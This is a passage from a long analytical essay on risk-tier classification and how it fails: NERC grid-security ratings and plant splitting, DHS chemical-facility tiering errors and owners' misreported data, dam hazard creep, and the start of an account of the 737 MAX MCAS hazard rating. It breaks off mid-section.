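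Some owners could also escape a rating by withdrawing their equipment. Blackstart units are generators that can start without power from the grid, so operators need them to recover from a widespread blackout. Version 4 made every blackstart unit in a restoration plan critical. Version 5 made them low unless they met another criterion. Dale Peterson reports that the drafting committee feared owners would stop offering the service to avoid the compliance costs, and thought having fewer blackstart units would be worse than having less protected ones. Peterson replied that other critical assets depend on these units in a widespread blackout. When the grid operator MISO raised a similar concern in 2012 about plants that must keep running for the grid to stay reliable, FERC suggested that owners could recover the cost through the rates they charge. That removes the reason to withdraw without lowering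 the rating.

### Dividing a plant to stay below 1,500 MW

Owners who wanted to keep their plants running could instead leave the medium tier by splitting up their control systems. Suppose one control system runs two 800 MW units. An intruder could use it to stop 1,600 MW, so it is rated medium. If the owner gives each unit its own system, neither system can affect more than 800 MW, and both are rated low.

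Dale Peterson's *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), written while Version 5 was still a draft, warned owners that splitting units would replace an expensive but fairly predictable compliance process with a much more open-ended analysis of their control systems. Many owners went ahead. NERC's 2022 review presents this as a success because the criterion led owners to find shared systems and break them up.

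Alrich (2015), a blog post about the standards, supports that view with the good argument that a fully divided plant is in principle no different from several small plants on the same site. Alrich also observes that almost every compliance specialist he has heard discuss the work describes it as moving the plant from medium to low. The lower tier was clearly part of the attraction, but the owners had to make a real engineering change to get it. The practice would not show up as bunching in a list of plants by size, because the plant still generates 1,600 MW.

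Whether the division makes the grid safer depends on how separate the two systems really are, because each now has weaker required safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per year of breaking into a medium-tier system and a 10% chance of breaking into a low-tier one. (The figures are invented.) Before the division, the chance of losing both units is 2%. Afterwards it is

10% × c

where c is the chance that an attacker who has broken into one system can also break into the other. If the systems have nothing in common, c is 10%, the result is 1%, and the division has halved the risk. If the same contractor's password opens both, c is close to 100%, and the risk is about five times what it was. The division helps only if c is below 20%. An owner who keeps the medium-tier safeguards after dividing the plant gets the benefit without this cost, but the standard no longer requires it.

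### Many small sites at once

Separate sites can also share connections, but the plant criterion counts only units at a single location. NERC found that the great majority of power plants with low-impact systems generate less than 500 MW. Four 400 MW plants together exceed the 1,500 MW cut-off, but all four can still be rated low-impact.

In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. Two months later, NERC's board withdrew a pending change to the criteria that would have classified certain control centres as low-impact if they fell below a new cut-off. It also ordered a review of the low tier.

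The review team reported in October 2022 that low-impact systems really are low-impact individually, but that a coordinated attack on many of them could affect a whole interconnection, one of the large regions in which the grid operates as a single system. Intruders with remote access and malicious software were the most serious threats. The rules at the time did not require companies to check remote users' identities before letting them into a network with low-impact systems.

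The team kept the cut-offs and proposed stronger safeguards for the low tier. Companies would have to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious communications. NERC reasoned that tracking every low-impact device individually would draw effort away from more important systems. Raising the minimum safeguards also avoids having to guess which group of small sites an attacker might choose.

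The change took a long time. NERC (2023) records that the board accepted the report in November 2022 and asked for work to begin on its recommendations. NERC submitted the new standard, CIP-003-11, in December 2024. FERC approved it on 19 March 2026, more than five years after the SolarWinds attack came to light and nearly 17 years after Assante's warning about attacks on many assets at once. Companies have further time to comply. An earlier, narrower rule on vendors' remote access to low-impact systems also took years. FERC approved it in March 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023), but it did not become enforceable until April 2026, according to Tenable's *How to prepare for NERC CIP compliance deadlines in 2026 and beyond* (2026).

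Cost is unlikely to explain the delay. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) estimates that each of 1,673 US companies will spend about $15,000 on paperwork over three years, and that small companies will spend roughly another $19,000 to put the controls in place.

Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard did not go far enough. Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect intruders but not to respond to them. Ravnitzky wanted companies to divide their networks, or take equivalent measures, to stop intruders from moving between systems. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans, and that the new controls should make such movement harder. It encouraged NERC to work on response times but declined to order a new study of the threat, since NERC had just published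 a broader plan, the CIP Roadmap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that FERC had also closed a wider inquiry into the standards in 2025, partly because NERC had reviewed the low tier and proposed CIP-003-11.

Meanwhile, low-impact systems make up a growing share of what the grid depends on, according to Georgoulis's account of the January 2026 Roadmap in *CIP Roadmap*. These systems include many of the smaller solar, wind and battery sites that connect through power electronics. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, called the amount of equipment outside the medium and high tiers a security risk. Owners may also take a low rating as a sign that a system needs little attention. *2024 CIP Themes and Lessons Learned* (2024), by the ERO Enterprise, which consists of NERC and its regional bodies, lists "insufficient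 commitment to low impact CIP programs" among its four main concerns.

FERC approved CIP-002-8 and the new low-tier safeguards on the same day. FERC (2026) says the updated definition of a control centre should help companies identify high-risk assets. The plant cut-off is still 1,500 MW, as in NERC's 2011 proposal. This cut-off is based on how much generation one system can affect, but the danger Assante described depends on how many systems one attacker can reach.

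NERC is now considering a larger change. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a possible move to standards that set security objectives and give companies more freedom in how to meet them, partly because more companies are using cloud services. Such standards could suit new technology better than rules written around physical equipment. If companies were also given more freedom to decide which systems need protection, NERC would again have the problem it had in 2009.

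## Chemical plants rated on data they reported themselves

From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rated American chemical plants by the harm terrorists could do with their chemicals, under a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). DHS used its own computer models, whereas power companies had once chosen their own methods for deciding which assets were critical. Plant owners supplied the data, and until 2016 DHS checked their figures only at plants it had already rated high-risk. Both the models and the data contained errors, but errors in the models probably put more plants in the wrong tier.

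### From a survey to a tier

DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site holding at least that much had to report, unless it belonged to an exempt group such as waterworks or nuclear facilities. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The rules covered many sites outside the chemical industry, including food factories and universities.

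Owners used an online survey called the Top-Screen to report where their plant was, which chemicals it held and how much of each. They had 60 days from acquiring a listed chemical to submit it, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that later ran the programme. DHS then used models to estimate the harm if an attacker released the chemicals on site, stole them for use elsewhere, or sabotaged a shipment.

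Plants with low scores had no further duties unless their chemicals changed. The others submitted an assessment of their weak points, and DHS then gave each a final tier, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 4. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed CFATS for years. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) counted 3,495 plants with a final tier that January, including 117 in tier 1 and 1,932 in tier 4.

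Every high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, on subjects such as fencing, access control, background checks and cybersecurity. Owners chose their own measures, and DHS decided whether they were strong enough, expecting more from plants in higher tiers. Some of the paperwork also varied:

| | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could use an industry security programme in place of DHS's vulnerability assessment | No | No | Yes |
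| Could use a faster approval process, from 2015 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Had to update the survey | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 3 years |

For years, a correct tier did not guarantee much protection. DHS did not begin telling plants that it had approved their security plans until December 2012, more than five years after the programme started. In 2013, GAO calculated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to clear the backlog of about 3,120 plans. DHS then sped up its reviews, and by 2015 GAO expected it to finish within a year. But by February 2015, 34 of 69 inspected plants had missed a deadline for at least one security measure their owners had promised.

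### Errors in the models

In May 2010, CFATS staff found that an error in the rating software had put about 250 plants in the wrong tier. The Washington Times (2012) reports, citing a memo by congressional staff, that a DHS official made a "conscious decision" not to tell upper management. The senior official responsible for the programme learned of the error only in June 2011. DHS corrected it that month and lowered the ratings of about 250 plants. About 100 of these later left the programme. No plant moved to a higher tier, according to a DHS statement quoted by PharmTech.

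DHS knew for at least a year that it was rating these plants too high and did not fix the problem. Some owners may have bought equipment they did not need. Owners had good reason to complain about too high a rating, but would have found it hard to show that the model was wrong because, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology*, much of the method is sensitive or classified.

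DHS found another defect in October 2012. The model had left out population density for about 150 plants outside the continental United States, in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Leaving out nearby residents should make a plant look safer than it is, but DHS expected the correction to affect only about two plants, which were unlikely to change tier because they already had ratings for other chemicals.

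GAO described broader problems with the model in 2013. The government's own guidance defined risk as a combination of consequence (the harm a successful attack would do), threat (how likely someone is to attempt one) and vulnerability (how likely the attempt is to succeed). The model left out parts of each:

- **Consequence:** It counted human casualties but no economic damage.
- **Threat:** It ignored threat for the roughly 90% of tiered plants that were there because of theft. For the rest it used data that were five years old, although DHS updated those data annually. Officials told GAO they had not known the figures were out of date.
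- **Vulnerability:** It treated every plant as equally easy to attack, whatever its location or security.

DHS asked owners about their security but left the answers out of the rating because it had not verified them and had noticed that owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. Officials preferred to consider vulnerability later, when they reviewed security plans and inspected plants.

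Leaving existing security out of a rating can be reasonably defended, because if DHS gave a plant a lower tier for having a fence, it would repeat the EPA's mistake with the telephone backup. But this argument does not apply to a plant's location, old threat data or economic damage.

### The 2015 check on reported distances

DHS refused to rely on owners' answers about security, but it did rely on the "distance of concern" that plants with toxic chemicals had to report. This was the radius within which a poisonous cloud could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. Owners calculated it with an online EPA tool, and DHS used it to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

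GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) tested these distances. The auditors drew a simple random sample of 475 plants from the 36,811 that had submitted surveys since 2007. Of these, 91 held toxic chemicals above the threshold. For each one, the auditors followed DHS's instructions to enter the plant's reported chemicals, quantities and terrain into the calculator, then compared the result with the distance the owner had given.

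One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia had reported 0.9 miles, when the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the true danger zone was at least

(2.4 / 0.9)² ≈ 7

times as large as the one reported. If people lived evenly across the area, DHS would have counted only about a seventh of those at risk.

GAO's headline was that more than 2,700 of an estimated 6,400 plants, or 44%, had misreported the distance. Those figures are deliberately cautious, because they come from the lower ends of the statistical ranges. The central estimates are higher:

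| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with a toxic release threat | 7,749 | 6,409 to 9,092 |
| Plants that misreported the distance | 4,173 | 2,798 to 5,822 |
| Plants that understated the distance | 2,384 | 1,213 to 4,129 |
| High-risk plants possibly in the wrong tier | 85 | 2 to 543 |

On the central estimates, 54% of these plants misreported the distance, and 57% of the errors made the plant look safer than it was.

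The number of plants in the wrong tier is much less certain. DHS reran its rating tool with corrected distances for the sampled plants and found one whose tier might change. The figure of 85 comes from scaling up that one plant, and GAO could not verify DHS's result because it had no access to the tool. DHS explained that the distance was only one of several factors in the rating. Most tiered plants were also in the programme because of the risk of theft, for which the distance did not matter.

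### Gaming or confusion

The instructions were confusing. When owners use the calculator for the EPA's accident rules, they may count dikes, enclosures and drains that would contain a spill. DHS told them not to count these for its survey, because a terrorist would release the chemical on purpose. DHS officials had assumed that owners would get the distance right because they already knew the calculator, but an owner who copied the EPA figure into the DHS survey could unintentionally understate the distance.

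The pattern of errors also suggests confusion. GAO's estimates imply that about 49 of the 91 tested plants had the distance wrong, 28 of them too short and 21 too long. Owners trying to reach a lower tier would not report too long a distance, which overstates the danger. In Gujarat, by contrast, the false pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. An owner who falsified only the distance would also have left the correct quantity in the same survey, where DHS could have used it to check the calculation.

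However, GAO's test accepted the reported quantities as true, so it could not have caught the most obvious way to cheat. An owner who halved the amount of chlorine on the form and then calculated the distance correctly would have passed. Owners also had an incentive to under-rate their plants, because DHS did not verify the distances reported by plants outside the high-risk group. Penalties were rare too. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports five penalty orders since fiscal year 2015, totaling less than $39,000, for missing surveys and inadequate security plans.

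Owners certainly responded to the tiers in other ways. By early 2012, about 700 plants had cut their stocks of listed chemicals to lower their risk level, according to The Washington Times. These cuts may have improved safety, but some may only have moved the danger. A United Steelworkers representative told a Senate committee in 2014 that union members had described rail cars full of hazardous chemicals standing for days just outside plant fences.

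Some owners did not report at all. In April 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The plant held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but DHS did not know it existed. DHS then compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 plants that seemed to be missing from its own. GAO found in 2015 that nearly half had already reported, but 1,056 did owe a survey. Only 24 of those proved to be high-risk, and another 44 were still under review. This suggests that most of the plants that had failed to report were not high-risk, though DHS could find only plants that the EPA already knew about.

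The evidence points mainly to confusion over the distances. There is little evidence on whether owners misreported their quantities, which would have been a more effective way to cheat.

### Re-tiering every plant

DHS could have checked the distances much earlier, since it had kept the survey data needed to calculate them. In October 2016 it introduced a new survey and began modelling the affected area itself. It also reviewed the old surveys from plants with toxic chemicals and identified the 158 plants that could do the most harm. By April 2018 it had reassessed all of them.

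Staff also began checking nearly all surveys by hand before issuing a rating. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 submissions from 1,799 plants. Most contained common mistakes, such as the wrong flammability rating for a chemical. These mistakes are further evidence that owners found the survey hard to fill in.

DHS began using the new rating method at the same time. It included economic damage and revised how DHS scored threat, vulnerability and casualties. Outside reviewers had made 44 recommendations about the old method, and by May 2018 DHS had addressed or was addressing 39 of them. The other five needed a change to the regulations.

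DHS then applied the new method to the whole population of plants. It contacted about 27,000 that had reported before and asked them to submit the new survey, according to a DHS update for the industry. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 plants, including 2,367 new ones, and rated 3,500 of them high-risk. GAO reports most of the movements, and subtraction gives the number that stayed where they were:

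| Old rating | New rating | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Not high-risk | High-risk | 889 |
| High-risk | Not high-risk | 430 |
| High-risk | High-risk, in a different tier | 1,345 |
| High-risk | High-risk, in the same tier | 1,001 |
| None (new to the programme) | High-risk | 265 |

Only 36% of the plants that had been high-risk kept their old tier. More than twice as many plants entered the high-risk group as left it. The 889 that entered had not had to meet any of the programme's security requirements before, but they were only about 4% of the plants that DHS had previously rated as not high-risk.

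GAO does not say how many of the 1,345 plants moved up a tier and how many moved down. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog, plants tended to move down if their only listed chemicals were ones that thieves could turn into weapons of mass effect, because the new physics-based models gave lower estimates of the danger in the same situation. Plants with toxic or flammable chemicals moved in both directions because of better population data. More plants also became high-risk because the new method scored certain ingredients for chemical weapons differently.

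Some plants moved because their chemicals had changed since their last survey, rather than because their old rating was wrong. The new method could also be wrong in places, and outsiders cannot check it. Even so, far more plants moved than the 85 that GAO linked to misreported distances. Verifying every owner's figures would have left most of the old model's faults in place.

### When a plant's stock changed

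Between these large corrections, DHS relied on owners, who had to submit a new survey when their chemicals changed. DHS then rated the plant again. A factory that first stored a listed chemical on 1 March, for example, had until the end of April to report it. The rating could also go down. An owner who had changed the plant or reduced its stocks could ask DHS to discuss the tier, as the CFATS Knowledge Center (2010) explained, and could leave the programme once DHS had confirmed that the chemicals were gone.

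Owners had a good reason to report a reduction promptly and less reason to report an increase. At high-risk plants, DHS could discover an unreported increase through the survey updates every two or three years or through inspectors, who compared the survey with what was on site. Neither check applied to the 88% of assessed plants outside the high-risk group. If one of those plants tripled its stock of chlorine, DHS would probably not find out unless the owner reported it.

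### The end of the programme

Congress had authorised CFATS only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports. The authority expired on 28 July, and CISA could no longer require plants to report their chemicals, submit to inspections or follow their security plans. It cancelled upcoming inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, and its roughly 100 inspectors could not process reports.

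Congress has not restored the programme. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* described it as discontinued. About 3,200 plants were high-risk when it ended, and their owners now decide how much security the plants need. CISA has no way to collect the information needed to identify high-risk plants, so it cannot tell which have become more dangerous since 2023. It still offers voluntary help, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

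As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how losing the programme had affected security. GAO asked to examine the old CFATS data, but CISA no longer keeps them in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged the data too unreliable to use. If Congress revived the programme, DHS would probably have to survey and rate every plant again.

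## Dams whose hazard rating rises as people settle downstream

A chemical plant's owner had to report again when the plant's stock changed, but a dam's rating can rise even if its owner changes nothing, because the rating depends on who would be in the path of the water if the dam failed. American engineers call this hazard creep. Regulators often notice it late, but the longest delays tend to come after the re-rating, when somebody has to pay for a stronger dam.

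### Rating the harm a failure would cause

States regulate most American dams, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs a national programme that supports them. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) define three levels of hazard potential:

| Hazard potential | Probable deaths if the dam fails | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Small, mostly on the owner's property |
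| Significant | None | Economic or environmental damage, or loss of essential services |
| High | One or more | Any amount, including none |

The rater assumes that the dam fails and works out where the water would go. She uses the worst failure that is reasonably likely, which may happen during a storm when the river is already high. She does not count people who would only be passing through, such as walkers. She also cannot assume that residents would escape in time, because an evacuation plan should not replace a well-built dam.

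The rating doesn't depend on how likely the dam is to fail, so a sound dam above a town is rated a higher hazard than a crumbling one above an empty field. Inspectors record a dam's condition separately, on a scale from satisfactory to unsatisfactory.

Moving up a tier most affects the requirements for the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past the dam. A low-hazard dam commonly needs a spillway that can pass a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. A high-hazard dam generally needs one that can pass the probable maximum flood, which is far larger and rarer, according to *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)*, a guide for dam engineers. The owner of a high-hazard dam typically also needs an emergency action plan with maps of the area that would flood.

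Building upstream can also raise a dam's rating, because more rain runs off paved or cleared land into the reservoir (FEMA, 2020). The dam itself may attract the houses that raise its rating. It protects the land below from ordinary floods, and a dam failure would typically flood a much larger area than the flood zone on FEMA's maps, according to the Western Dam Engineering Technical Note (2016).

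### Equalizer Dam

An irrigation company owns Equalizer Dam, a 20-foot earth dam near Loveland, Colorado, that dates from 1902. *Equalizer Dam (Colorado)*, a case study reviewed by an engineer at the state's water agency, covers the dam's history up to 2019. Until the late 1990s, a failure would have damaged little downstream, and the state rated the dam's hazard low. Work in 1999 improved the spillway and repaired the slopes. The 20-foot-wide spillway could pass the 1% flood, which was all the low tier required.

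In the early 2000s developers covered the farmland below the dam with shops and housing, including an apartment complex at the foot of the dam. By 2003 a consultant was studying what the high tier would require, and found that the dam would need another 375 feet of spillway. Colorado allows a smaller spillway if a dam failure during a flood would cause no deaths or damage beyond what the flood would cause anyway, but the apartments were too close to the dam for that exception to apply. The state did not move the dam from low to high until 2009.

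The owner now had to provide for the flood from the heaviest rainfall considered possible at the site. A spillway large enough for that flood was too expensive. Armouring the dam so that water could flow over the top without washing it away would have cost more than $2 million. The owner and the community would not accept removing the dam, because the lake had become the centrepiece of the new development. Raising the dam would have pushed water back into the canal that feeds the lake.

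In 2019 the owner was still comparing options with the city and the developer, such as splitting the lake into several ponds, and planned to finish preliminary designs in 2020. By then ten years had passed since the state corrected the dam's hazard rating, so most of the delay came after the correction. The delay may save the owner money, because a new study of extreme rainfall could reduce the size of the flood the dam has to withstand.

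### How much of the national increase is real

The US Army Corps of Engineers compiles the National Inventory of Dams from state and federal reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023) gives 9,921 high-hazard dams in 2000 and 14,934 in January 2023, an increase of about half. FEMA considers hazard creep the main reason that ratings rise. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) agrees, and ASCE's *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025) puts the growth since 2012 at 20%. Other counts come from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (2020), which represents state regulators:

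| Date of data | High-hazard dams | All dams listed | High-hazard share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | 13,990 | Over 84,000 | 17% | Association of State Dam Safety Officials |
| 2019 | 15,621 | 91,457 | 17% | Association of State Dam Safety Officials |
| 2020 | 15,080 | Over 90,000 | 16% | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2023 | 14,934 | About 91,700 | 16% | Congressional Research Service |
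| August 2024 | Over 16,700 | Over 92,000 | 18% | ASCE |

These totals are a poor measure of hazard creep. Between about 2011 and 2019, the number of high-hazard dams rose by roughly 1,600, but the whole inventory grew by about 7,000 and the high-hazard share stayed the same. Much of the increase could therefore be dams that agencies had not listed before. The later fall was probably due to missing data, because ratings rarely go down. In January 2023 the inventory had no hazard rating for 11,545 dams, and the Congressional Research Service had to use 2019 data for Texas in its map of high-hazard dams. Part of the rise that followed probably came from missing ratings being filled in.

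Definitions of high hazard also changed. Before 1998, some agencies' definitions allowed for up to ten deaths. An agency that switched to FEMA's threshold of one death could have moved dams up a tier even if no new homes had been built downstream.

A fixed group of dams gives better evidence. The Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS), part of the Department of Agriculture, helped local governments build nearly 12,000 flood-control dams, most of them between 1954 and 1980. According to GAO's *Watershed Dams* (2025), most started in the low tier, and 2,474 were high-hazard by August 2024. The department's inspector general (USDA OIG) had counted 1,711 in the 2000s, six years into a programme to rehabilitate these dams. The number of high-hazard dams therefore rose by about 45%, and new listings can't explain much of the increase because the group has hardly grown. Some of it may come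 from regulators reclassifying dams that already had houses downstream at the earlier count.

### Out-of-date ratings in Georgia

Georgia has unusually good figures on how many dam ratings may have been out of date. The state began regulating dams after the Kelly Barnes Dam failed in 1977 and killed 39 people. It places dams whose failure would probably kill someone in Category I and the rest in Category II. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Safe Dams Program* (2002) counted 390 dams in Category I that July. Staff knew of another 382 in Category II that might belong in Category I. Moving all of them would have nearly doubled the size of Category I, though some would surely have stayed in Category II.

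To settle each case, an engineer had to model the flood that a dam failure would cause. Staff completed 80 of these models in two years, far more than before, but the backlog still grew from 267 to 358, so about 170 dams must have joined it. Staff had also not reassessed 524 Category II dams within the five years that state law allowed.

The programme had been spending nearly all its resources on yearly inspections of Category I dams. The auditors suggested that it reconsider, because the dams it had not yet rated high might be a much greater threat. The security staff at the Tennessee Valley Authority had similarly put off reviewing systems with low ratings.

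Programme staff knew of 118 dams that probably threatened lives but were too small for the law to cover, and they estimated that a proper search might find 300. The state's lawyers concluded that the law did not let staff count people on a highway below a dam, although most of the other state programmes the auditors surveyed counted them.

These figures are more than twenty years old. At the time, the programme had just hired five engineers and expected to finish the overdue reassessments by October 2003.

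### Who has to notice a new house

FEMA's guidelines recommend reviewing a dam's rating at every inspection, or at least every five years. Georgia has no safety requirements for Category II dams, but it checks what lies downstream of them at least once every five years, according to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's *Safe Dams Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A rule published by the Iowa Legislature (2025) goes further, requiring a re-evaluation after any change in downstream land use.

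Someone has to notice new houses downstream before a dam's rating can be raised. McCormick, a dam safety official quoted in the trade publication NS Energy, says that people who build a house have no formal process for telling the dam's owner or regulator. Inspectors also have too little time to look for new houses. ASCE calculates that one state inspector may be responsible for 190 dams. In the NRCS group, GAO found that 32% of the significant- and high-hazard dams still within their planned life were overdue for their five-yearly formal inspection, by three years on average. NRCS does not require these inspections for low-hazard dams, where unnoticed new housing would matter most.

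Rules that require a new rating only when the owner changes the object miss changes in its surroundings, such as the opening of a school across the road from the hypothetical fuel depot. Someone has to check the surroundings on a schedule, or the people who change them have to report the changes.

Under the Georgia Department of Natural Resources' *Inventory and Classification* rule, a local government that issues a building permit must send the state information for review if the project might push a dam into Category I. The owner then has ten days to request an inspection to show the owner and the local government how far the dam falls short of Category I's higher standard. The timing is good because nothing has been built yet. But in 2002 the state's lawyers found that the dam programme had no power to act against local governments that failed to report.

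A dam's owner, who often knows the valley best, has good reason to object to new housing downstream before it is built. Once people have moved in, reporting them may only leave the owner with the cost of upgrading the dam.

### Who pays, and what happens if nobody does

The owner generally pays for the upgrade, and the developer whose houses made it necessary usually pays nothing. The guide to hazard creep lists some ways to change this. States could make developers share the cost. Owners could buy the land below their dams, or the right to keep it empty, or they could include a larger spillway when first building the dam. All of these work best before the houses exist. Private owners hold 63% of the dams in the inventory, and many cannot afford to rehabilitate or remove them, a Maryland regulator told ASCE (2026).

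An upgrade can go quickly with outside money. In 1967 the predecessor of the Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS) built the Y-14 dam to protect pasture and farmland in Gwinnett County, Georgia, near Atlanta. *Upgrading the NRCS Y-14 Dam in Gwinnett County* (Hudock, Humphries and colleagues, 2005) describes how suburbs later grew around it, until a failure would have flooded 56 homes and businesses. The dam's designers had sized the spillways for 16 inches of rain in six hours. Engineers later calculated that 15.25 inches would send water over the top, probably in part because of building upstream.

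Georgia's standard for the high tier was half the probable maximum rainfall, or 15.25 inches. Federal funding required the full amount, 30.5 inches. The county met the federal standard by building a 180-foot-wide concrete spillway over the top of the dam. Crews began placing the concrete in August 2003 and finished the project that November. It cost an estimated $1.7 million, of which the county paid 35%, or about $600,000.

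The Natural Resources Conservation Service rehabilitated only 183 dams between 2002 and October 2024, about eight a year. A separate federal grant programme for high-hazard dams may receive up to $60 million a year, but Congress gave it nothing in the regular budgets for 2023 and 2024. The American Society of Civil Engineers reports that non-federal high-hazard dams need $37.4 billion of work, which would take the programme more than 600 years to fund at $60 million a year.

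An owner who cannot pay usually keeps operating the dam. The state may order a lower water level in the meantime, which reduces the chance of a failure and the size of the flood if the dam fails. In 2019, The Denver Post found that 27 of Colorado's 432 high-hazard dams were in unsatisfactory condition, 12 of them for more than five years.

There seems to be no national count of dams that states have re-rated but owners have not upgraded. ASCE's figure of 2,522 high-hazard dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition is a weak substitute. It includes dams whose only problem is decay, and it can leave out a dam like Equalizer, which was in satisfactory condition in 2019 even though its spillway was far smaller than its tier requires. The NRCS database doesn't help either, because GAO found that it had no condition rating for 84% of the agency's high-hazard dams.

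Re-rating a dam can protect people before anyone pays for construction, because an emergency plan is much cheaper than a spillway. About 82% of state-regulated high-hazard dams have an emergency plan. When the Edenville Dam in Michigan failed in 2020, roughly 11,000 people had to leave their homes and nobody died. Investigators gave much of the credit to an earlier exercise of the dam's emergency plan. A hydropower dam in Nebraska had no formal plan because it was not rated high-hazard. An icy flood destroyed it in March 2019, and the failure killed someone.

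## The Boeing 737 MAX control system redesigned after its hazard rating

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016, after rating the system's hazard, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move part of the tail, but kept the same rating. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

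### Four tiers of failure

Aviation regulators rate failures instead of whole systems. For each way a system could go wrong, the manufacturer judges the effect on the aircraft and its crew. The rating then determines how rare the failure has to be. Engineers commonly use these limits:

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
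| Major | Less control, less backup or noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a system that could cause one needs some kind of backup. Indonesian investigators quoted by the aviation site AirInsight explain that failures rated hazardous or catastrophic also require two analyses that major ones do not. One starts with the failure of each part and works out the consequences. The other, a fault tree, starts with the bad outcome and works back to everything that could cause it.

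### Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft

The FAA certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the work to selected employees of the manufacturer, who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays their wages, which makes the arrangement close to self-assessment.

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegation as common around the world, and safe if the regulator stays involved. But about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for five families of aircraft. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured the employees who acted for the FAA.

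The FAA delegated more certification plans to Boeing's unit as the project went on, according to a Department of Transportation OIG (2020) timeline summarised in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In late 2013 the unit was responsible for 28 of 87 plans. Three years later it was responsible for 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when the FAA certified the aircraft, it was responsible for all of them. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated those too.

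The age of the 737 also narrowed the review. The FAA first certified the design in 1967, and under its Changed Product Rule the maker of an updated aircraft must reassess only the changed parts and whatever they affect. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Gates (2021), *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing did not list MCAS among them. Its engineers did not regard the software as new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker.

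Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Southwest Airlines, an important customer, did not want its experienced 737 pilots to need simulator training for the MAX. According to The Columbian, minutes of a June 2013 meeting show that Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not require more training.

### The first version and its rating

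The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres, such as tight turns at high speed, and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of movement.

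Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It rated this failure "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping, the control column getting heavier or the trim wheel turning beside them. They could then pull back on the column or use switches to move the stabiliser back. If the movement continued, they would follow an existing checklist and cut off power to the stabiliser's motor.

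Pilots tried this in a simulator, where Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the other alarms such a sensor would set off.

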